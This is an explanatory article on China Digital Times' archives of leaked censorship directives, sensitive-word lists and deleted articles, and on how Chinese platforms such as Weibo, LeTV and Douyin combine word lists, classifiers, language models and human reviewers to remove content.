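# China Digital Times and the record of Chinese internet censorship

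## What China Digital Times collects and how it checks it

China Digital Times (CDT) is a bilingual news website and archive in Berkeley, California. It collects material that Chinese authorities and internet companies have tried to keep from the public: leaked censorship orders, lists of words that Chinese websites block, and copies of articles that have disappeared from the Chinese internet. Journalists and researchers use this material as evidence of how Chinese censorship works.

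Xiao Qiang started China Digital Times (CDT) in autumn 2003 at the Graduate School of Journalism of the University of California, Berkeley. According to the site, its first post, by the journalist John Battelle, appeared on 12 September that year. Xiao had trained as a physicist in China and was a doctoral student in the United States in 1989, when the Chinese army crushed the Tiananmen protests. He left physics for human rights work and ran the New York group Human Rights in China from 1991 to 2002. He is still CDT's editor-in-chief.

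The Chinese edition tends to publish earlier and more than the English edition, which translates a selection and adds background. For example, the English summary of deleted articles for September 2026 came out on 2 November, while the Chinese tally for November was ready on 2 December. The Great Firewall, China's national system for blocking foreign websites, blocks CDT, so readers on the mainland need circumvention software to reach it.

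For years CDT received grants from the National Endowment for Democracy (NED), a private American foundation that depends on money from the US Congress. In February 2025 NED announced that it could not access that money, which funds nearly all its grants, and CDT's grant was frozen too. That November NED gave its annual Democracy Award to CDT and the Campaign for Uyghurs. CDT also asks readers for donations and, according to its About page, earns commissions on Amazon purchases. The page lists no amounts, but CDT is a tax-exempt charity, so its annual US tax returns, which show the totals, are public.

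This funding deserves scrutiny because it came from the legislature of a rival government, through a foundation with a declared political purpose. The National Endowment for Democracy's *NED 2025 Democracy Awards Honor Champions of Faith, Freedom, and Courage* (2025) praised the winners for "confronting the Chinese Communist Party's repression of speech and belief". A Berkeley research group that Xiao directs has also received State Department money. Readers can check much of the record for fabrication without trusting CDT. It prints the Chinese text of orders beside the translation, anyone with access to a Chinese platform can repeat a search test, and the archive lists the original address of each deleted article. Biased selection is harder to detect, because editors choose what to save and translate, and none of these checks would expose a document they left out. The funding therefore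 matters less for whether a given item is genuine than for any claim about what Chinese censors mostly do.

Many party and state offices issue directives, which tell media or platforms what to delete, block, play down or promote. Platforms are companies, such as Weibo or WeChat, that host users' posts, articles or videos. China Digital Times' *Latest Directives from the Ministry of Truth* (2010) put the Communist Party's Central Propaganda Department at the top, with a bureau of the State Council Information Office sending large news sites very specific instructions every day, often several times. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, has since taken over the supervision of websites, and provincial and city offices issue their own orders. Platforms obey because they are legally responsible for what users post. Rules in force since March 2020 list 11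 kinds of illegal content and 9 kinds of "undesirable" content, according to the anoni.net community's *中國數字時代 404 文庫 2026 年 9 月收錄的被刪文章* (2026), a digest of China Digital Times' archive for September 2026. A platform that finds such content must act at once, keep a record and report to the authorities. The categories are as broad as "spreading rumours", so platforms rely on directives to know what they cover at a given time. Platforms comply by filtering content before publication and deleting it afterwards, using word lists, classifiers (programs trained on labelled examples to sort content into categories) and reviewers (employees who check content by hand).

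### Directives

CDT publishes leaked directives in a series called Minitrue, short for the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Chinese journalists and bloggers were already using the name for the propaganda authorities. An official gives an instruction to a newsroom or website, a journalist or editor who has to carry it out posts it online, and CDT collects it. Occasionally a company's whole file leaks, as with the 718 directives to the video platform LeTV that Human Rights in China (2026) listed among CDT's publications.

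CDT then compares the order with what the official Chinese media later published, to confirm that outlets carried it out. This comparison is stronger evidence for some orders than for others. In June 2010, after a gunman shot a police officer in Guangzhou, a directive told all media to use only the copy supplied by the city police and to keep the story off the front page. Compliance with an order like that is easy to detect, because near-identical police text on the inside pages of several papers is hard to explain otherwise. Another order from the same month told media not to report strikes. A lack of strike coverage could result from that order, but editors could just as easily have avoided the subject out of caution.

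The comparison also tests only whether outlets behaved as the order required, so a directive forged by someone who had already read the papers would pass, and a genuine one that editors ignored would fail. CDT's posts from 2010 and 2014 mention the comparison but don't list the articles used, so a reader who wants to check a particular order has to repeat the comparison.

China Digital Times (CDT) warned in 2014 that officials sometimes give directives orally, so the published text may not be exact. Translation can also change the wording. The directive under that warning told websites to delete two *New York Times* stories about the financier Xiao Jianhua. CDT's English version gives the newspaper's English headlines, one of which is "China Financier Defends Companies' Deals". The Chinese order gives the Chinese headline, which says that Xiao's company had responded about buying shares from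 relatives of President Xi Jinping. Xi's name is therefore missing from the translated order, although CDT's background note mentions his family among those Xiao did business with.

A line in the 2010 batch has a different kind of translation error. In the English, the authorities announce that "the fourth stage of the gaokao", the university entrance exam, is complete and that a directive follows. The Chinese reads more naturally as a remark by the leaker, who had just taken the Band 4 exam, a college English test, and was passing on a directive. It is safer to check the Chinese before basing an argument on a particular phrase.

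CDT's dates need similar care. The date given may be the day an order leaked rather than the day it was issued, and the time difference between Beijing and California can shift it again. China Digital Times (2012) translated a set of orders about the floods that struck Beijing on 21 July 2012 and gave 21 July as the day its Chinese edition first posted them. One order refers to "yesterday's rainstorms", which dates it to 22 July in Beijing, when it was still 21 July in Berkeley.

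Those flood orders name the offices that issued them, all in the Beijing city government or party committee. The propaganda department wanted stories of human kindness in the storm, and told Youth League branches to organise favourable comments and reposts. The city news office banned reports of a cave-in at a subway construction site. The internet propaganda office ordered the removal of an essay by the writer Li Chengpeng. In the Xiao Jianhua case, CDT withheld the issuing body's name to protect the source, presumably because naming the issuer of an order that only a few people received could help identify who leaked it. Without the issuer's name, researchers cannot tell a national ban from a local one, and a count of "central" directives based on CDT's series will be too low by an unknown number.

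### Sensitive-word lists

A sensitive-word list is a list of terms that a platform uses to block content or flag it for review. CDT has obtained such lists from inside a company and built its own by testing from outside, and the two kinds of list support different claims.

The best-known leak came from Baidu, China's largest search engine. In spring 2009 an employee leaked working documents from its department that handled censorship, and CDT published them in instalments, including *Baidu’s Internal Monitoring and Censorship Document Leaked (3)* (2009) on 28 April. The files ran from November 2008 to March 2009. According to Webcertain's *Baidu censorship documents leaked*, a post on a marketing firm's blog, they contained forbidden topics and words, censorship guidelines, operating instructions and staff performance records. Such a leak reveals the company's own terms and gives some idea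 of what employees did with them, which outside tests cannot do.

Jonathan Stray pointed out at the time that the 798 blacklisted web addresses in the leaked Baidu files seemed to include no pornography. He also noted that the keyword list lacked "Charter 08", the democracy manifesto published the previous December. Either Baidu handled these through some other list or the leak was incomplete. A word's absence from the files is therefore weak evidence that Baidu allowed it.

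CDT's own lists come mostly from Weibo, Sina's microblogging service. The Chinese edition calls this standing project 敏感词开源研究, "open-source research on sensitive words". Readers send in terms they suspect Weibo of blocking. CDT searches Weibo for each one and looks for an automated notice that "relevant laws and regulations" prevent the display of results. If the notice appears, CDT adds the term and the test date to a public spreadsheet. A list that China Digital Times (2013) published that April included "martial law", "one party holds power" and several rude names for the former president Jiang Zemin. CDT ran those tests in simplified characters and noted that the same words in traditional characters sometimes gave different results.

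Blocks come and go, so the date of each test matters. By 2016 CDT had recorded 264 blocked terms connected with the crackdown of 4 June 1989, a third of them references to the date. Some are codes, such as "square of eight" for 64. Others are ordinary words, such as "today", that Weibo blocked around the anniversary and released a few days later. In 2012 the Shanghai stock market fell 64.89 points on the anniversary, and Weibo blocked "index" and "stock exchange". In February 2018 "immortality" was one of the terms people used to mock the plan to let Xi Jinping stay in office. CDT's spreadsheet records different results for it on the 26th and the 28th. An entry on the list shows that Weibo blocked a search on a certain day, but not that the word is banned now or that Weibo deleted posts containing it.

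The test also misses some censorship. China Digital Times' *Five Years of Sensitive Words on June Fourth* (2016) called its own list "by no means comprehensive" because CDT can confirm a block only when the notice appears, and Sina has at times changed the notice or returned harmless results instead. A search for "June 4th" might bring up wedding anniversaries. When CDT tried "democracy movement", the search returned results, but the top one accused Chinese activists of taking money from foreign intelligence agencies. Under CDT's rule, that term does not count as blocked, though someone had plainly manipulated the results.

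Comparing lists from different researchers gives some sense of how much any single method catches. In 2014 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, combined 13 lists of Chinese keywords. CDT's was the second largest, with 2,448 terms. Researchers had extracted several of the others directly from chat programs, which yields every keyword in that version of the program, including ones outsiders wouldn't have thought to test. The name of the dissident Wei Jingsheng was on all 13 lists. But the lists contain 13,627 entries and only 9,054 different keywords, so at least about half of the keywords appear on just one list. This is partly because the lists cover different companies and years, and partly because the methods differ. Although CDT's list is good evidence that Weibo blocked particular searches, it doesn't reliably show everything Weibo blocked.

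### The 404 archive

The third collection, which CDT calls the 404 archive (404文库) after the error code for a missing page, holds whole articles. CDT had long reposted endangered articles under that label, and in 2021 it set up a list page to make them searchable. An entry gives the article's original address, platform, topic and a deletion date, with a link to CDT's saved copy. China Digital Times' *【404文库】中国数字时代2026年11月404文章统计* (2026) reported 39 additions for November 2026, bringing the total to 2,785. Several concerned Jing Shuren, who received a four-year prison sentence after helping migrant workers claim unpaid wages. Others dealt with the arrest of the environmental campaigner Zhang Wenbin and the suicide of an associate professor at Yan'an University.

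On the archive's list page, according to anoni.net, CDT warns that limited staff time and the way it gathers articles make these figures incomplete, and that they do not represent Chinese censorship as a whole. CDT can archive a deleted article only if it has a copy from before the deletion, so the collection leans towards writers and subjects that its editors already watch. Of the 31 articles added for September 2026, 29 came from WeChat public accounts, the channels on which people and organisations publish articles to followers. None came from Weibo, though Weibo may still have deleted posts that month.

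The monthly totals are also based on when CDT posted each article on its site, according to anoni.net, so some of September's 31 may have disappeared earlier. In November's list, five entries dated 5 to 8 November have higher page numbers on CDT's site than entries dated the 27th, which suggests that CDT added them at the end of the month and backdated them. The English monthly summaries also discuss articles that weren't deleted. September's covered three pieces on an extortion case involving police in Shaoyang, in Hunan province, but only one of the three had been deleted.

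A dead link does not show who removed the article or why. On its list page, CDT attributes the great majority of disappearances to censorship but says a few authors may have taken down their own work under pressure. The archive has no field for the reason, and CDT would usually have no way of knowing it. anoni.net searched the text of the 2020 content rules and found no clause requiring a platform to notify the author of a deletion or hear an objection. A draft revision of a separate regulation, which the CAC released for comment in July 2026, would require platforms to accept appeals from users. The largest platforms would have to deal with appeals within 24 hours if the dispute concerns illegal or undesirable content. As of 8 November, anoni.net had found no sign that the CAC had issued the revision in final form.

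## Tracing an order from the regulator to the deleted post

When an article disappears from WeChat, an outsider sees only the dead link. Leaks from inside two Chinese companies show the steps before that. The file of 718 directives to the video platform LeTV, which CDT put online on 22 June 2026, is the best source on what the authorities ordered and what they wanted companies to report back. Shift logs from Weibo's censorship department cover the step in between, when managers told reviewers what to do with particular posts.

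In outline, a regulator sends an order to a platform's liaison staff. Managers turn it into terms for the sensitive-word list and instructions for reviewers. Software blocks some posts before publication and flags others, and reviewers decide whether to delete, hide or leave alone each flagged post. The platform then counts what it has removed and reports to the regulator, sometimes with details of the people who posted.

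### What the regulators ordered and counted

The LeTV directives run from 2 March 2017 to 10 March 2020 and average about two every three days. Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster created by the US Congress, reports in *乐视流出档案披露中国网络审查细节* (2026) that 2017 and 2019 have more entries than the other years. Regulators may have sent fewer orders in 2018, or the leaked file may have gaps.

The directives require separate figures for filtered and deleted items. Some orders set fixed times for reporting both figures for the previous 24 hours, along with a table and "prominent samples". Users of the 404 archive will almost never find filtered material there, because no reader had a chance to save a copy. The two figures also give the regulator a rough check on the platform, since every deleted item got past the filter. Neither Radio Free Asia's account of the file nor the other detailed press account gives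 the totals that LeTV sent back, so they don't show whether filtering or deletion removed more.

Content about Xi Jinping had its own reporting template. In *乐视718条审查令曝光 揭中共删帖流程* (2026), The Epoch Times, a newspaper founded by followers of the banned Falun Gong movement, lists seven categories of "negative harmful information" about him. They include his health, education, wealth and private life, "negative hype" about his relatives, and articles reposted from abroad. They also include negative content linking Xi to policies, senior appointments, social controversies or trips.

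Fixed categories would have let an official compare one day's figures with the next. They also made work for LeTV, where a person or program had to sort each item after catching it. If a filter stops a post because it contains Xi's name, the match doesn't show whether the post is about his wealth or about a policy.

Orders about Tibet used a similar breakdown, with categories including rumours, separatism and bomb-making instructions. One heading was "310", for 10 March, the anniversary of the 1959 uprising in Lhasa. On 1 January 2019 a directive about Xinjiang required LeTV to count deleted and filtered items "spreading 'wall-climbing' software and how to use it to people in Xinjiang". Wall-climbing is Chinese slang for getting round the Great Firewall.

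That order defines the forbidden content partly by its audience. A video on how to install such software uses the same words whether its viewers live in Xinjiang or Shanghai. LeTV could have found the video with a word list, but it would have needed more information, such as a mention of the region in the title or the users' locations, to know that the video belonged in this count.

Some of the figures measured public interest rather than removal. According to The Epoch Times, the numbers LeTV had to supply on diplomatic topics, such as the case of the Huawei executive Meng Wanzhou, included clicks, media reports and user comments. The authorities were apparently also using the platform to find out what people were talking about. Other directives demanded samples, information about the poster and screenshots. With samples, a regulator could see what the platform had counted in its totals.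 The authorities could also use the screenshots to keep a copy of a post after it was deleted.

### From an order to a word list or a review standard

Li Xiaohong, a former employee of a mainland platform, told Radio Free Asia that companies turn an order into keywords, standards for reviewers or a special clean-up task. Two LeTV directives from the start of the Covid-19 pandemic help explain why keywords are not enough. Li Wenliang, a Wuhan doctor whom police had reprimanded for warning colleagues about the virus, died on 7 February 2020. A directive that day barred reports from using the term "whistleblower", which a platform can add to a keyword list within minutes.

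The directive of 2 January was harder to automate. It required reports on the "pneumonia of unknown cause" in Wuhan to follow information from the authorities, without groundless speculation. Blocking the word "pneumonia" would have removed official announcements as well as speculation, so someone had to compare a report's claims with what the authorities had announced.

Zou Qian, a former news website employee, told The Epoch Times that the site's list of banned words grew almost every day. The authorities do not hand out a complete list. Batke and Edelson, in *II. Service-Level Censorship*, part of a report for the online magazine ChinaFile, suggest this is because a platform could use any gap in an official list as an excuse for leaving something up. Companies therefore compile their own lists, which differ from one another, and can set their software to react only to combinations of words.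 A search engine employee told an interviewer that "concentration camp" was sensitive only when it appeared with "Xinjiang".

Two other LeTV leaks cover filtering and deletion. One is the company's sensitive-word list for 2017, and the other is a partial record of the videos and programmes it took down in 2015 and 2016. The three sets of files cover different periods, which limits how far a single case can be traced through them. The directives and the word list overlap only in 2017, so a researcher can check whether the key names in an order from that year are on the list. The takedown records end before the first directive in the file, so the orders matching those removals have to come from elsewhere in CDT's archive.

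In March 2015, China Digital Times published an order about an air pollution documentary that might be traceable to a deletion: "Video websites are to delete 'Under the Dome.' Take care to control related commentary." If LeTV's takedown records list the film, that would be evidence that the company carried out the order. The film's absence would be only weak evidence that it didn't, because the records are incomplete.

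China Digital Times (2021) published an English translation of a leaked screenshot from September 2021 that lists each directive with its "censorship standards". On 14 September, a Beijing court dismissed a sexual harassment case that the screenwriter Zhou Xiaoxuan, known online as Xianzi, had brought against the television host Zhu Jun. A directive time-stamped 16:36 that day reads: "Do not report on Zhou _ _'s lawsuit against Zhu Jun, no exceptions."

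The standard below it widens the ban from reporting to "any content" and adds Zhou's screen name, "Xianzi." Both changes make the order easier to apply to ordinary users, most of whom weren't reporting on the case. Many would have written the screen name instead of Zhou's legal name, so a filter for only the legal name would have missed their posts.

The screenshot's other directive, on reforms to the university entrance exam, limited recipients to authoritative local sources. The standards for this directive vary by type of content. The standard for video and graphics repeats the rule about sources, while the one for comments requires staff to review every comment on related articles and control the direction of the discussion. Readers rarely cite a source when they comment, so a rule about sources would have been of little use there.

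CDT's Chinese editors warned that they could not verify the screenshot. Parts of the text are missing, and CDT does not name the company whose standards these were. The order about Zhou does fit what platforms did. They permanently closed accounts that used one hashtag in support of the lawsuit and gave one- or two-week suspensions to accounts that used another. But these penalties are weak evidence that the screenshot is genuine, because platforms had been censoring discussion of the case for three years and would probably have done so again after the ruling without this directive.

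### The Southern Weekly protest

A case from January 2013 shows the reviewers' work more closely. Journalists at *Southern Weekly*, an outspoken newspaper in Guangdong province, found that someone had rewritten their new year editorial to praise the Communist Party. They blamed Tuo Zhen, the provincial propaganda chief, and demanded on Weibo that he resign. Some went on strike, and a couple of hundred supporters gathered outside the newspaper's headquarters.

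The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), a press freedom group in New York, later obtained Weibo's internal instructions from those days. According to CPJ's *The business of censorship*, a former employee supplied several hundred pages of logs, which contain most of the censorship department's internal orders between April 2011 and late 2014. Each log covers one day or night shift. Weibo's parent company, Sina, declined to verify the logs. CPJ compared the entries with directives that CDT had published.

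| Date in 2013 | Directive published by CDT | Instruction in Weibo's logs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January | Reporters and editors must not discuss the editorial on any public platform | Clear attacks on Tuo and calls for his resignation; leave ordinary mentions and ordinary negative posts |
| 4 January | | Do not be stricter than Tencent, a rival in microblogging |
| 7 January | Media must keep journalists from voicing support for *Southern Weekly* and must reprint an editorial from the party-owned *Global Times* | Mainly disable sharing; hide extreme posts that attack the party or its leaders or call for protests |
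| 9 January | | "Completely" kill news about the resignation of the *Beijing News* publisher, who was under pressure to reprint the *Global Times* editorial |

The dates and subject match, but the two columns contain different orders. Both CDT directives address news organisations and their staff. As CPJ describes them, neither mentions calls for Tuo's resignation or sets rules for the public's posts. The instructions to reviewers probably came from either a separate order to Weibo or the managers' own judgement of what the propaganda authorities wanted.

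The former employee said that a government-relations specialist at Sina received separate orders from various agencies through the messaging apps QQ and WeChat and passed them to the managers. Many of the orders were urgent and specified exactly which posts or accounts to remove. Even the Ministry of Agriculture could demand a deletion. The specialist also went to government meetings and came back with much vaguer guidelines. CDT's directives are good evidence that the *Southern Weekly* affair worried the authorities on those dates, and the logs are good evidence of how Weibo responded, but the message that would connect them is missing.

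Reviewers could not have carried out the instruction of 3 January with a word list alone. Posts demanding Tuo's resignation and posts describing the dispute would both contain his name. Adding "resign" to the list would catch more of the demands, but it would also catch posts arguing that he should not resign, and it would miss a post saying that Guangdong deserved a better propaganda chief. Reviewers were also supposed to leave up "ordinary negative" posts, which no particular word distinguishes from attacks. A classifier might learn some of these differences from examples, but someone would still have to set it to prioritize calls for Tuo's resignation that day.

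Weibo therefore combined software with human review. In most cases an algorithm first flagged suspicious posts, and the department's roughly 150 employees then followed the current log to decide what to do with them. The search-engine employee whom Batke and Edelson cite said in 2024 that frontline reviewers at that company checked more than 10,000 items a day, which leaves less than three seconds per item in an eight-hour shift.

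In June 2011, after street vendors clashed with security guards in Guangzhou, Weibo's managers told reviewers to take no action on official reports or emergency appeals for help, and to censor claims that the government had fired first. For posts that only described events, the decision depended on how many people had forwarded them. If few had, the reviewer was to start by disabling sharing. If many had and the reviewer was unsure, a supervisor had to decide.

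A month later, after a deadly attack on a police station in Hotan, Xinjiang, the managers allowed much less. Reviewers could leave up reposts of official news but had to censor anything directed at ethnic policies or the police.

As these instructions suggest, deletion was one of several measures. Disabling sharing left a post readable but slowed its spread. Only its author could see an "invisible" post. CPJ found that hiding posts this way was one of Weibo's most common methods. It also leaves a gap in outside records, because authors who don't know that a post is hidden have no reason to tell CDT, and checking from their own accounts would still show the post.

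Managers often chose the mildest measure that would work, because heavy censorship drives users away. The entry about Tencent on 4 January reflects that concern. Censoring too little was also dangerous. Fanfou, China's first microblogging service, went offline for 16 months in 2009 and 2010 after its users posted about riots in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang.

Because of these competing incentives, a platform's own figures don't reliably show how well it obeys orders, and the authorities have looked for other ways to check. According to Batke and Edelson, government purchasing records show that in 2020 the CAC hired an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to develop an automated inspector. The system would post forbidden material on commercial platforms and test how they responded in real time.

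### When platforms report their users

LeTV had to supply details that the authorities could use to identify who had posted. A scholar surnamed Tang told Radio Free Asia that platforms keep a record of the account, the number of clicks, how far a post spread and what the platform did about it. Users can see that a post is gone, but may not know that this record exists or could later be used against them.

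Weibo's logs contain more specific instructions about whom to report. In March 2012, during a dispute over whether the television presenter Yang Lan had become a US citizen, managers told the next shift to delete posts by "small users" and report "big users". Batke and Edelson cite a 2021 study by Mary Gallagher and Blake Miller, who found that decisions to report a user depended more on the user's influence and the post's spread than on the post's topic. Their statistical analysis used only Weibo entries from 2012, so the finding may not hold for LeTV or for later years.

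Reporting a user does not always lead to an arrest. Officials may try to win over an influential user or watch that person more closely. But some entries were clearly useful to the police. In April 2011, during a strike by taxi and truck drivers, managers told staff to keep the IP addresses of users whose posts incited or mobilised others. An IP address identifies an internet connection and can help police find the person behind an account.

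In July 2013, after police detained the activist Xu Zhiyong, Weibo managers wanted immediate reports of anything unusual involving two lawyers, Chen Jiangang and Liu Weiguo. Police detained Liu the same day. Weibo may not have caused his detention, since he was Xu's defence lawyer and police probably already knew of him.

The journalist Liu Hu's case is similarly unclear. Police arrested Liu in August 2013 over Weibo posts that accused officials of corruption, and he spent a year in prison. CPJ found two log entries that appear to be orders to censor posts about the arrest, but the entries don't show whether Weibo had given the police any information beforehand.

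The clearest link comes from the former employee who leaked the logs. The employee said police used information from the company to harass people when a political rumour had spread widely or around anniversaries of the Tiananmen crackdown. The employee also recalled a manager in Weibo's Tianjin office telling staff to hand in a form because the police needed it to arrest people.

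## Judging how much of the work machines do

Weibo's logs end in 2014 and the LeTV directives in March 2020, before Chinese companies began offering large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can follow written instructions. Leaks and tests from 2025 and 2026 cover part of the period since then, and suggest that software usually checks a post before any reviewer does. None of them includes a count of the decisions the software then makes alone, so that number is much harder to estimate.

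### What each technique can catch

An invented post helps to compare the techniques. Suppose a delivery company fines its riders for being late during a storm, and one of them writes on Weibo: "Rain all week, and they fine us for being late. Chen Sheng was late once too." Chen was a conscript in 209 BC. In the traditional account, heavy rain held up his unit, the penalty for lateness was death, and he started a revolt that helped bring down the Qin dynasty. Many Chinese readers know the story from school, and some would take the post as a hint that the riders should rebel.

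Exact matching against a sensitive-word list is fast and takes little computing power, but it would let this post through, since "rain", "late" and "Chen Sheng" are all ordinary terms. Adding Chen's name to the list would catch the post, but it would also block history homework about him. Blocking only the combination of "Chen Sheng" and "late" would hardly reduce that problem, because the historical story is about lateness too. The riders could also switch to Wu Guang, who led the revolt with Chen.

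A classifier trained on enough labelled examples of labour protest can catch a call to strike that contains no listed word. But the rider's post resembles thousands of permitted complaints about weather and work, so a classifier would probably let it through until reviewers had labelled similar posts as forbidden. Image classifiers learn visual patterns in the same way. If the rider posted the sentence as a screenshot, the platform would need software to extract the text before it could run any of its text checks.

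A language model could connect the name, the rain and the lateness with the revolt without a labelled example. It can also apply a rule written in ordinary language, like Weibo's 2013 instruction to remove attacks on an official but leave ordinary negative posts.

But the model would detect the same allusion in a student's joke about a late bus. Telling the two apart would require knowing that the writer delivers food and that riders in the city are talking about a strike. A platform could supply some of this information. A manager would still have to decide how much risk to accept that day, and a reviewer might have to settle the doubtful cases.

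The order of the checks matters too. If a platform uses a word list to choose which posts get a closer look, the rider's post never reaches the language model. It might stay up until it becomes popular enough for someone to notice.

### The files leaked in 2025

In June 2025 the Australian broadcaster ABC described more than 230 pages of censorship instructions from Chinese platforms. Bang Xiao (2025) reports in *Leaked files reveal China is using AI to erase history of Tiananmen* that industry insiders supplied the files. The platforms had prepared the instructions for companies that manage creators' accounts on services such as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok.

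Every post first goes through machine review. A video that attracts a large audience or matches a sensitive pattern enters a "traffic pool", where it may go through up to four levels of human review. The rider's joke could therefore stay up with 50 readers but be sent to a human reviewer once it had 50,000.

A 2022 training manual for Douyin's reviewers labels the photograph of the "Tank Man", who stood in front of a column of tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989, a "subversive picture". It adds that an algorithm could instantly flag even "one banana and four apples in a line". The manual is good evidence of what Douyin wanted its software to do, but weaker evidence of how well it works, because the ABC gives no figures for how many such pictures the software catches or how many ordinary photographs of fruit it wrongly flags.

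Liu Lipeng, a former Weibo reviewer, told the ABC that reviewers had to flag objects lined up like the tanks "before there was AI", so the software has apparently taken over a check that people used to do. People still do a lot of the other work. The files describe exams for reviewers, targets of hundreds of posts an hour and programs that track each reviewer's speed and accuracy.

The ABC also says that reviewers use the Tiananmen images and text collected in the files to train AI tools under the CAC's direction. It introduces this with "The ABC understands" and cites no specific document, so the claim deserves less weight than the quotations from the manuals.

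Another leak, from March 2025, concerns language models directly. Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found a dataset on an unsecured server linked to Baidu. The American technology site TechCrunch reported on the dataset that month, as did *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025) from China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media.

Accounts of the leaked dataset's size differ. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes a 300-gigabyte dataset with 133,000 pieces of content and prompts. Apostol (2025), in *Advanced Chinese AI Censorship System Exposed by Dataset Leaked Online*, describes the 133,000 as the examples that TechCrunch analysed from within the 300 gigabytes. Apostol's version is more likely, because 300 gigabytes divided by 133,000 is more than 2 megabytes per item, while a Chinese article of 2,000 characters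 takes up about 6 kilobytes. The server probably held much more than those texts.

Each article that China Media Project describes comes with the same prompt, which describes the language model as "a meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management" and instructs it to put the article into one of 38 categories. The highest-priority categories are military matters, social developments and current affairs. Others include sport and culture. The articles date from roughly February to December 2024. When China Media Project pasted the prompt and an article into Baidu's Ernie Bot, the chatbot returned a category in a format that other programs can read, so the job didn't require a specially built censorship model.

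The prompt is for labelling articles by topic, not for deciding whether to delete them. One item in the dataset was a bulletin about goodwill between Chinese and Indian soldiers on their border, which was the official line. A platform could use such labels to find posts to remove, but a company could also use them for "public opinion monitoring", an industry that tracks online discussion for paying clients. In 2013, 57 per cent of those clients were local governments, and others were commercial brands. The labels weren't entirely consistent, since articles about officials sentenced for corruption appeared in two categories.

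The dataset's owner is unknown. China Media Project could not confirm that the data came from Baidu, although its article later refers to "Baidu's dataset". Baidu rents out server space, so the files may have belonged to a customer. It is also unclear whether a regulator or a company devised the categories, and whether anyone used the system on live posts.

China Media Project also repeats Chinese state television's figure that machines now do about 60 per cent of data labelling. Data labelling means tagging material to train AI systems of every kind, so the figure does not measure how much censorship is automated.

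### Xiao Qiang's view and the case for people

Xiao Qiang has been writing about automated control since before language models were in wide use. In January 2019 he published *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* in the *Journal of Democracy*, a publication of CDT's longtime funder, NED. He was mainly concerned with prediction, and wrote that big data would help officials "anticipate protests and even major surges in online public opinion" and act before opposition grew. The system he described also relied on people. The article mentions more than two million hired to monitor microblogs and report what they found.

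His comment on the 2025 dataset was about sorting rather than prediction. He said that older censorship relied on human labour for keyword filtering and manual review, and that a language model trained on instructions like the leaked ones "would significantly improve the efficiency and granularity of state-led information control". He was judging what such a model could do, and the dataset does not show that anyone had used one.

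Xiao Qiang co-authored *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026), a study of five Chinese chatbots that found "a persistent reliance on traditional, dated blocking strategies". The companies behind the chatbots, including Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance, had capable language models but still used separate filters to block questions and answers. This doesn't contradict his view of what the technology could do, but it is a reason not to assume that a company with a language model has stopped using word lists.

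Radio Free Asia's *萧强：民主与专制新冷战开打 “AI柔术”思维对抗庞大国家机器* (July 2026) reported his latest proposal, which is to use AI against the censors. It is called "AI jiujitsu" (AI柔术), after the martial art that turns an opponent's strength against them. Opponents of authoritarian rule would take apart the AI that China exports and adapt it to their own ends, so that it might become part of a free market in AI. This is a strategy rather than a finding, and it depends on outsiders being able to remove controls that Chinese developers put in.

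Nathan Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, is more doubtful about what the machines can do. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), he describes an "authoritarian data problem", in which harsher punishment makes people express dissent less openly and so leaves the state's software fewer examples to learn from. Users also keep inventing puns and euphemisms. Posts from foreign platforms could fill some of the gap, but Chinese users write differently there, and foreign workers hired to produce examples would miss much of the slang. Law argues that human reviewers therefore still make the final judgement in ambiguous cases.

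This argument is strong for classifiers, which need labelled examples, but weaker for language models, which can learn about Chen Sheng from history books that no censor has reason to remove. Even recent puns may not give much protection. In August 2025, police in the Sichuan city of Jiangyou beat people protesting over the handling of a bullying case, and users began writing "soy sauce", which sounds like the city's name. When China Media Project asked chatbots that month about the "soy sauce bullying incident", Baidu's Ernie-4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 both connected the pun with the case and gave some information about it, which the companies' controls did not stop. DeepSeek refused to discuss it.

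A word list would be enough to explain Law's opening example, which Law treats as a sign of powerful AI. In September 2025 a microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and long life. A WeChat user then joked to a colleague about "immortality", and the message never arrived. CDT already had "immortality" on its list of blocked Weibo searches in February 2018.

Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, quotes the political scientist Minxin Pei's view that millions of informers, more than cameras or AI, have enabled Beijing to suppress dissent. Weber agrees that intimidation works best when a person knocks on the door, but expects drones and robots to take over some of that work. Both are writing about surveillance, but their argument also bears on censorship because someone who fears a visit from the police may never write a post that software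 or reviewers would otherwise remove.

### When harmless material disappears

Odd mistakes often look like the work of a machine. In July 2026 Human Rights in China listed CDT's translation of an essay, "How Do These Comments Break the Rules?" In it, a WeChat blogger finds no logic in how the platform flagged readers' innocuous comments. In another CDT translation, a blogger describes choosing 100 comments to display and later finding that about 40 had disappeared. This rate covers only one blogger's comments, which may have been unusually political, so it isn't an estimate for WeChat as a whole.

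A stranger case came that same July, the day after Xi spoke at a ceremony for the Communist Party's 105th anniversary. Tencent's QQ Space apparently blocked "100 Heartwarming Seconds", a video from the event made by the central committee of the Communist Youth League. The notice cited a "suspected violation of national policies and regulations". It is hard to believe that anyone meant to block a video from the party's own celebration.

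Even so, the notice doesn't show what went wrong. A word list might have flagged the title, or an image classifier might have flagged Xi's face. A reviewer with hundreds of posts to check in an hour might have rejected anything that showed Xi. Tencent might also have restricted who could post material about the ceremony, in which case the block was deliberate. The blogger's missing comments have just as many possible causes. The ABC's files include a memo with the instruction to reviewers, "Delete first. Review later." Under that instruction, losing harmless comments is acceptable, whichever system removes them.

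Reposting a blocked comment would help show what blocked it. If it disappears at once every time but stays up with one word changed, a word list is the likely cause. Erratic results would suggest a classifier or a human reviewer, but would not easily distinguish between them. Even a comment deleted long after posting may have been removed automatically, because a platform can rerun its software on old comments after updating a word list.

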